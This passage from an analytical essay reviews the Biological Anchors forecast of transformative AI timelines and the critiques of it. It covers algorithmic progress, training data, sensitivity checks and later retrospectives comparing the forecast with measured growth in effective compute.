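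The finding also undermines the idea that algorithmic progress has a single rate. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever-larger transformers that use a mixture of experts, a design that activates only part of the network at a time. The series becomes about 63% more efficient each year relative to LSTMs, but its advantage over ordinary transformers of the same size stays constant at twofold. A forecaster can therefore measure rapid progress against an old baseline even if the best current methods are not improving.

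The larger figures are uncertain because the biggest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and small errors in the slope become large when the trend is extended to the computing power used in 2023. Better-tuned LSTMs might also narrow the gap. The study stops at 2023, so it leaves out later gains from reinforcement learning and from models that reason at length before answering. According to a 2025 analysis by Whitfill, the earlier estimate of 22,000 may be about ten times too high, because the more efficient models also tended to be larger.

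Jacob Cannell, a commenter who mostly sided with Shulman, had expected something like this in 2021. He wrote that important algorithmic advances tend to change how performance scales, and that the real uncertainty lay there. He also disputed the dialogue's claim that the brain is half a million times less efficient than physics allows, arguing that fast and reliable computation needs far more energy than the theoretical minimum and that brains are already close to the practical limit. Adele Lopez replied that Cannell's point was about energy, whereas Yudkowsky's argument requires only that a better-designed mind could do the same work with fewer operations.

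### Training data as the bottleneck

Shulman and Kosoy argued over computation and algorithms, but a commenter under Karnofsky's reply thought training data might be the scarce input. GPT-3 learned by predicting the next word, and the internet had plenty of text for that. If this approach did not produce transformative AI, researchers would have no obvious use for more computation until somebody worked out what data or simulated environments to train on. Cotra had mentioned the problem only briefly.

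Kokotajlo thought money would solve the data problem. A company that spent $10 billion on computation could spend another $1 billion to pay 2,000 professionals $100,000 a year for five years to collect data and build environments. He also argued that humans show general intelligence doesn't require much data, and that Cotra's 10% chance that no anchor suffices already covers the possibility that data is a severe obstacle.

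The commenter, who had worked on tests of language ability, replied that people think data is easy to buy because they remember the kinds that were, such as translated sentences and labelled pictures. It is much harder to know what data would teach the skills a transformative system needs, or to test whether a model has learned them. The human example also gives Cotra's model little support, because a new transformer lacks what a long evolutionary process has built into a baby's brain.

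Karnofsky agreed with most of this and considered it a stronger objection than the ones Yudkowsky had focused on. He still found Cotra's dates reasonable, because several decades is a long time and researchers would work on getting data once computation was plentiful. For instance, they could record scientists at work or have AI systems compete with one another, as animals and people did during evolution.

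This is a plausible reason to expect the obstacle to be overcome eventually, but it doesn't show when, and Cotra's model has no separate term for it. The measurements of algorithmic progress don't settle the question. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data. They cite a comparison in which most older collections of web text were within a factor of three of each other in efficiency, but those collections are text for language models, and that kind of data was never scarce.

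### Keeping the framework without the anchors

Kokotajlo uses Cotra's model in a way that avoids much of the argument about biology. He replaces her six anchors with his own probabilities for each order of magnitude of computation that transformative AI might need, drawing on the anchors and everything else he knows about AI. The rest of the model then turns these probabilities into dates. Someone worried about data or paradigm shifts could add a term for each. He thought Yudkowsky's objections justified changes of this kind but not abandoning the framework, particularly since people need some forecast to decide, for example, whether to start a graduate degree.

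Shimi replied that this does not address the hardest part. Yudkowsky's main claim is that nobody knows how much computation AGI needs, and a forecaster who enters a personal estimate still needs evidence for it. Shimi saw none in the discussion. Somebody who knew how to turn computation into AGI would know how to build it, and by then there would be little time left to forecast.

That sets too high a standard. Another commenter suggested looking at how much computation AI systems use to match people on various tasks, and how that amount changes over time. Such comparisons are evidence about AGI even for someone who cannot build it, but they are weak evidence if AGI needs a method that scales very differently. The chess and transformer results show how large that difference can be. Kokotajlo's version makes the judgement explicit, so two people can see exactly where they disagree. In *AI Timelines*,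 a later debate with Cotra, he named this input as the main difference between them and put the centre of his estimate a few orders of magnitude below hers.

Other forecasters also kept the framework. Epoch AI's *direct approach interactive model* combines spending, hardware prices and algorithmic progress much as Cotra did, but replaces the anchors with a bound on the computation required, derived from how language models improve with scale. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* uses experienced forecasters' predictions from a tournament on existential risk to infer values for several of Cotra's inputs. The forecasters differed substantially from her on hardware costs, spending and algorithmic efficiency. The tournament had no question about how much computation a transformative model would need, so the organisers used Cotra's estimate.

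## Scott Alexander's verdict in 2022 and his second look in 2026

In 2022, Alexander concluded in *Biological Anchors* that a reader with no expertise in forecasting should hardly change their mind after reading Cotra's report and Yudkowsky's critique. In 2026, he checked Cotra's forecast against the data and found its date about twenty years too late, mostly because of one input.

### Ships as large as the Moon

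Alexander starts with a parody of the method. A scientist in Victorian Britain wants to know when people will build ships that travel through space. The Moon travels through space, and the scientist believes it is about 350 kilometres across (a tenth of its true size), so spaceships will arrive when ships reach that length. The largest ships measured about 100 metres in 1843 and 200 metres in 1858. The scientist allows 18 years for each further doubling:

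350,000 m / 200 m = 1,750, or about 10.8 doublings

1858 + 10.8 × 18 ≈ 2052

Alexander picked the inputs so the answer would match Cotra's median. The scientist tracked an easily measured quantity, but spaceflight depended on someone working out how to build rockets.

Cotra's report answers that computation can substitute for understanding. A programmer who knows nothing about Go strategy could in principle search every possible game, and somebody who knows nothing about minds could rerun evolution. New ideas reduce the computation these methods need, and her model counts that reduction as algorithmic progress. Alexander's Victorian replies that people could always stand a ship on its end and climb it into space, so shipbuilders are only looking for something more efficient.

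The parody leaves out the evidence that Karnofsky's defence relies on. Larger neural networks were already doing better at a wide range of tasks in 2020, whereas longer ships got no closer to space than shorter ones.

Alexander was also nervous about how well the forecasts agreed. By his account, Cotra's estimates of the required computation span seventeen orders of magnitude, yet four of her six anchors give dates within twenty years of 2050. Metaculus forecasters had a median of 2052, and a survey of 352 AI experts, done before her report, gave 2062. An optimist would say that good methods converge on the truth, as hundreds of proofs of Pythagoras's theorem do, while a pessimist would suspect that everyone adjusts their assumptions until the answer sounds reasonable, which is the suspicion behind Platt's law. Either way, the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Metaculus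 forecasters could have read Cotra's report and her anchors share assumptions about prices and spending.

### The sensitivity check

Cotra published a spreadsheet that lets readers change her inputs. Alexander changed several at once:

| Input | Cotra | Alexander | Effect on the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for algorithms to halve the computation needed | 2 to 3 years | 1.5 years | earlier |
| Time for the price of computation to halve | 2.5 years | 3.5 years | later |
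| Most that anyone would spend on one training run | 1% of GDP | 0.1% of GDP | later |
| Economic growth | 3% a year | 2% a year | later |

He also gave the lifetime anchor more weight and the genome anchor less. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065, and four of the anchors still gave dates between 2030 and 2070.

The changes partly cancel, so this is weaker evidence of robustness than it looks. Cheaper hardware and better algorithms together reduce the cost of a given training run about 1.7-fold a year at Cotra's rates and about 1.9-fold at Alexander's, so his faster algorithmic progress slightly more than offsets his more expensive hardware. The lower spending limit then pushes the date back. Changing one input at a time would have shown how much each mattered.

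Even that might have missed the importance of algorithms. Cotra assumed that better algorithms could reduce the computation required by a total of only two to five orders of magnitude, depending on the anchor. For the medium-horizon network, the limit is three orders of magnitude, or about ten halvings. At Alexander's faster rate, algorithms reach that limit in fifteen years and contribute nothing more after that.

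### An update that is not zero

One of two things that persuaded Alexander to give the report some weight was a table by Christiano comparing natural and human designs. Natural designs are usually better by a few orders of magnitude, and Cotra used this to justify assuming that an artificial network would need ten times the brain's computation. Alexander admits that the estimates in the table span five orders of magnitude and change over time. Human solar power, for example, was far worse than nature's a few decades ago and may be better a few decades from now. Still, the table made the comparison with brains seem less mystical to him, because it suggests a finite gap that a forecaster can add to the error bars. Because the table compares finished designs, it supports Cotra's estimate of the computation needed to run the model but provides little evidence about the computation needed to train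 it, where most of her uncertainty lies.

Alexander was also persuaded by Shulman's view that researchers find new methods once they have enough computation to try them. For these reasons, the report changed his views by an amount that was not "literally zero". The change was small because Cotra's date was close to the average of the surveys and forecasts he already trusted.

Alexander found it harder to decide whether to move towards Yudkowsky's view. Yudkowsky expects AGI earlier but deliberately gives no probabilities, so Alexander would be updating towards "a black box with 'EARLY' scrawled on it". He also doubted that updating would change anything he did. He was already frightened, and he compared Cotra to an astronomer who reassures a frightened student that the sun will explode in five minutes, not five seconds. Nor did he know of many thirty-year research programmes competing with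 five-year ones for money. He thought anyone with a promising programme of either kind could already get six or seven figures.

That may be true for a blogger, but Alexander conceded that a funder might have reason to care about the date. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), Yudkowsky says Open Philanthropy's staff told him that Cotra's report represented the foundation's views and that his institute should expect funding decisions to rest roughly on them. He asked whether anybody who expected AGI sooner had ever controlled substantial funding. One person replied that many staff had median AGI timelines under thirty years, and that most of the safety money went to work aimed at earlier and more dangerous scenarios, partly because staff thought they could do more about those. Yudkowsky answered that "just in case" grants tend to pay for papers that do more harm than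 good.

The reply is one person's impression of the grants. If it is right, Cotra's median had less influence than Yudkowsky feared, because most of the money was already going to work aimed at earlier dates. An earlier median might then have changed little, which supports Alexander's conclusion for a different reason.

### Where the date went wrong

Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) relies on a report card that John Crox published in 2025. Crox tested a revised version of Cotra's model against measurements by the research group Epoch AI. Tom Davidson had built that version in 2023 to include AI speeding up its own development.

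According to Alexander, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. They were close on spending and on the price of computation, though they ignored that companies would also train models for longer. They were far off on algorithmic progress, forecasting 30% a year when it was about 200%.

Cotra's spending forecast was unusually accurate. She predicted a $1 billion training run in 2025, and Epoch AI put the cost of training GPT-4.5, released early that year, at about $400 million, according to a comment under Crox's *Takeoff speeds update*. A reply to Yudkowsky's post points out that experienced forecasters asked in 2022 expected the largest run to cost $35 million in 2024 and only $100 million in 2030.

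Alexander puts the distance between the AI of 2020 and AGI at about twelve orders of magnitude of effective compute. The time needed to cover it is:

years = 12 / log₁₀(annual growth)

| Assumed growth in effective compute | Times per year | Years needed | Date, counting from 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's long-run rates multiplied together | 2.5 | 30 | 2050 |
| Forecast rate according to Alexander | 3.6 | 22 | 2042 |
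| Measured rate according to Alexander | 10.7 | 12 | 2032 |
| Measured rate according to Crox | 12 | 11 | 2031 |

Crox also gives 2.5 as the forecast rate in Davidson's model, which explains Cotra's date better than 3.6 does. The 3.6 figure may reflect the years before 2025, when Cotra expected spending to grow faster.

Alexander writes that putting Epoch's numbers into Davidson's model gives AGI in 2030. But Crox reports that the measured growth rates alone move full automation of the economy only from 2040 to late 2034. The rest of the change comes from lowering the computation required from 10^36 to 2×10^32 FLOP, measured with 2022 algorithms. Crox derived the lower figure by assuming that the systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, an estimate he calls hard to ground in data. So about half of the revision depends on a new guess at how much computation AGI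 needs, which Yudkowsky said nobody knew.

The growth rates are uncertain too. Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.1 times a year, well below the threefold figure. At that rate, with computation growing 3.6 times a year, the twelve orders of magnitude would take longer, about 14 years. But spending had not slowed by late 2026. In November, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported that Anthropic's spending on computation was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Those totals cover everything the companies run, so they are only indirect evidence of how fast the largest training runs are growing.

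Alexander attributes Cotra's error to her reliance on Hernandez and Brown's study of image recognition. He says researchers had already found the easy improvements in that field, while many remained at the frontier of AI. Hernandez and Brown's result amounts to progress of about 1.7 times a year, which Cotra reduced to about 1.3. But Epoch AI uses a later estimate of about 2.5 times a year for image recognition. Much of the error was therefore present within image recognition, even without considering language models.

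Alexander also says that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast very close. This is true only if one also removes Cotra's limit on the total gain. For her medium-horizon requirement of 3×10^34 FLOP, a simple calculation with her prices and spending gives a date of about 2044. If algorithms improve threefold a year indefinitely, the date moves up to about 2032. If they stop improving after three orders of magnitude, as she assumed, they reach that limit in about six years and the date is still about 2043. Alexander doesn't discuss the limit, though it was as important as the rate.

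### Which critics were right

Nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger, had argued that Bio Anchors was an elaborate wrapper around the assumption that computation would keep getting cheaper. Alexander thinks this was wrong as stated, because the model is useful once a reader grants that assumption. But nostalgebraist had added, almost as an aside, that Cotra spent less time on her forecast of algorithmic progress than on any other main input and based it on one paper about image classifiers. Alexander credits nostalgebraist with the general point that a complicated model can depend on one or two numbers that nobody has studied carefully.

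He also praises Marius Hobbhahn's *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022). Hobbhahn objected that Cotra treated the halving times for prices and algorithms as fixed numbers rather than distributions that change over time, which made the model too confident and gave too little probability to early dates. Hobbhahn's own version had a median of 2036. It assumed that algorithms double in efficiency every 1.3 to 1.6 years, or improve 1.5 to 1.7 times a year, which is still far below Epoch's figure. Among other changes that brought the date forward, it assumed that AI would need about a third of the brain's computation, where Cotra had assumed ten times the brain's. By December 2023 Hobbhahn's median was 2030 or earlier.

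Alexander is less worried about the anchors themselves. He says the highest and lowest roughly cancel out, and that keeping only the anchor based on a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days hardly changes the result. He isn't sure whether this is good luck or the method working as intended.

*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) argues that the cancelling should worry people. Suppose a government economist forecasts growth of 2.5%, but gives a 10% chance to the Second Coming ending all economic activity and another 10% to aliens arriving with miraculous technology. Nobody should trust the middle of that forecast, even if the extremes balance. Rough estimates work well when each guess is off by a factor of two or so, since five such guesses multiplied together usually land within a factor of five of the truth. If one of them has no connection to reality, combining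 it with the others doesn't help.

The economist comparison is a fair criticism of the evolution anchor if Cotra meant that anchor as a central estimate, but the neural-network anchors were based on measurements. The comparison also doesn't explain the error in the date, since Alexander's correction doesn't change the anchors.

Alexander also misreads Cotra's horizons, which describe feedback during training, not the length of task the trained model can complete. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long people take to do the longest tasks that an AI can usually complete. By early 2026 this was several hours and approaching a day. Alexander concludes that Cotra's short-horizon anchor is ruled out, because AI has passed that length without becoming AGI. But a model trained on short steps could still do a day's work, as the short-horizon anchor supposes, so METR's results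 don't count against the anchor and may even support it.

### Whether a paradigm shift has come

Yudkowsky expected AGI before Cotra's dates, either because deep learning would pay off sooner than she thought or because researchers would find another method first. Alexander thinks her dates were too late because deep learning paid off sooner. On a new paradigm, he writes that "no such shift has occurred". He sees one relevant break in the trends since her report. Around 2024, companies began training reasoning models, which learn by reinforcement to work through a problem at length before answering, and the length of task that AI could complete began rising faster. He considers this too small to be what Yudkowsky had predicted.

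*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence* says GPT-5 is exactly what Yudkowsky had predicted. Each earlier GPT model had used roughly a hundred times the training computation of the one before. GPT-5 used about 5×10^25 FLOP, only two and a half times as much as GPT-4, so much of its improvement must have come from something other than added computation. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) also says that GPT-5 probably does not have a much better pretrained model. This suggests that OpenAI expected more from reinforcement learning than from further pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text.

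One commenter defended Cotra, arguing that the computation models use to answer questions soon costs more than hiring people, and that reinforcement learning is between a thousand and a million times less efficient than pretraining. Reinforcement learning produced quick gains, the commenter argued, because companies had done so little of it before. On this view, reasoning models gave the field about two years of progress at almost no expense, but most of the remaining improvement will still come from scale.

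Whether this counts as a paradigm shift depends on what each person had predicted. Karnofsky, in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021), doubted that anyone should confidently expect a new paradigm to dominate by 2040. Deep learning had produced most breakthroughs for nearly a decade, and he suspected that earlier paradigms had changed so often because they were making less progress. Reasoning models are still large neural networks that start by learning to predict text, so his doubt has held up so far.

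Yudkowsky made a broader prediction in the dialogue, that the builders of AGI will use an approach that consumes computing power differently from the way Cotra imagines. Long reasoning before an answer fits that prediction, because her formula counts only the computation used in training and assumes that a running model uses a fixed amount per second. Reinforcement learning fits less well, because her idea of a horizon comes from it, and a model that learns from the outcome of hours-long tasks is close to her medium-horizon anchor.

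He had also suspected that the GPT design would stall not far beyond GPT-3. In December 2022, after ChatGPT appeared, he guessed that scaling it up would not be enough for AGI. GPT-4 was much more capable than GPT-3, which is evidence against an early stall. OpenAI's later turn to reinforcement learning is some evidence for the weaker claim that scaling alone was becoming a poor way to improve models. It doesn't show where scaling would have stopped helping, since the company may have just found a more efficient method.

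Reasoning models therefore look like a partial success for Yudkowsky. They changed how AI uses computation, but forecasters could still fit the change into Cotra's framework. Crox treats it as a possible increase in the rate of algorithmic progress, from threefold a year to tenfold or more. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* still measures progress in effective compute, though it estimates how much is required from the length of tasks AI can complete rather than from biology. Yudkowsky's history of chess programs and the Netflix Prize had suggested a change that would make such estimates useless.

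### The dates since then

In 2022 Cotra moved her original median forecast for transformative AI from about 2050 to 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. She later gave roughly even odds of 2031 or 2032 for a milestone well short of transformative AI. A reader of Alexander's 2026 essay reported that she had recently called AGI very likely within ten years but expected limited effects by 2030.

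Cotra's 2022 revision complicates Alexander's account, which blames one bad input. Another reader suggested that social pressure had determined a respectable date, and that Cotra would have adjusted something else to reach it if she had used a faster rate of algorithmic progress. Alexander replied that looking into the report had made him less suspicious, since she had only one suitable study of algorithmic progress to work from. The reader pointed out that she had shortened her dates in 2022 by making about five changes, none of them a simple increase in that rate. Those changes show that reasonable choices elsewhere in the model could have produced an earlier date in 2020, though they don't show that pressure influenced her.

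Kokotajlo had done something similar at the time, changing the inputs in Cotra's spreadsheet to values he preferred and getting a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky thought that getting either 2030 or 2050 from the same method showed that people begin with an intuition and look for inputs to match. Kokotajlo answered that working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he agreed that they still played a central part.

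Yudkowsky's own record is harder to judge. One person who replied to his post argued that Cotra's forecast had not clearly turned out less accurate than his. In 2017 he had bet at even odds that AI would kill everyone by 2030, and in December 2022 he wrote that children conceived then might have "a fair chance" of living to see kindergarten, which the person replying took to mean a median of about 2028. Neither date has passed. Yudkowsky answered that he had mainly told Cotra that nobody knew, and that he had called her dates too late only because people pressed him to say which way she was wrong.
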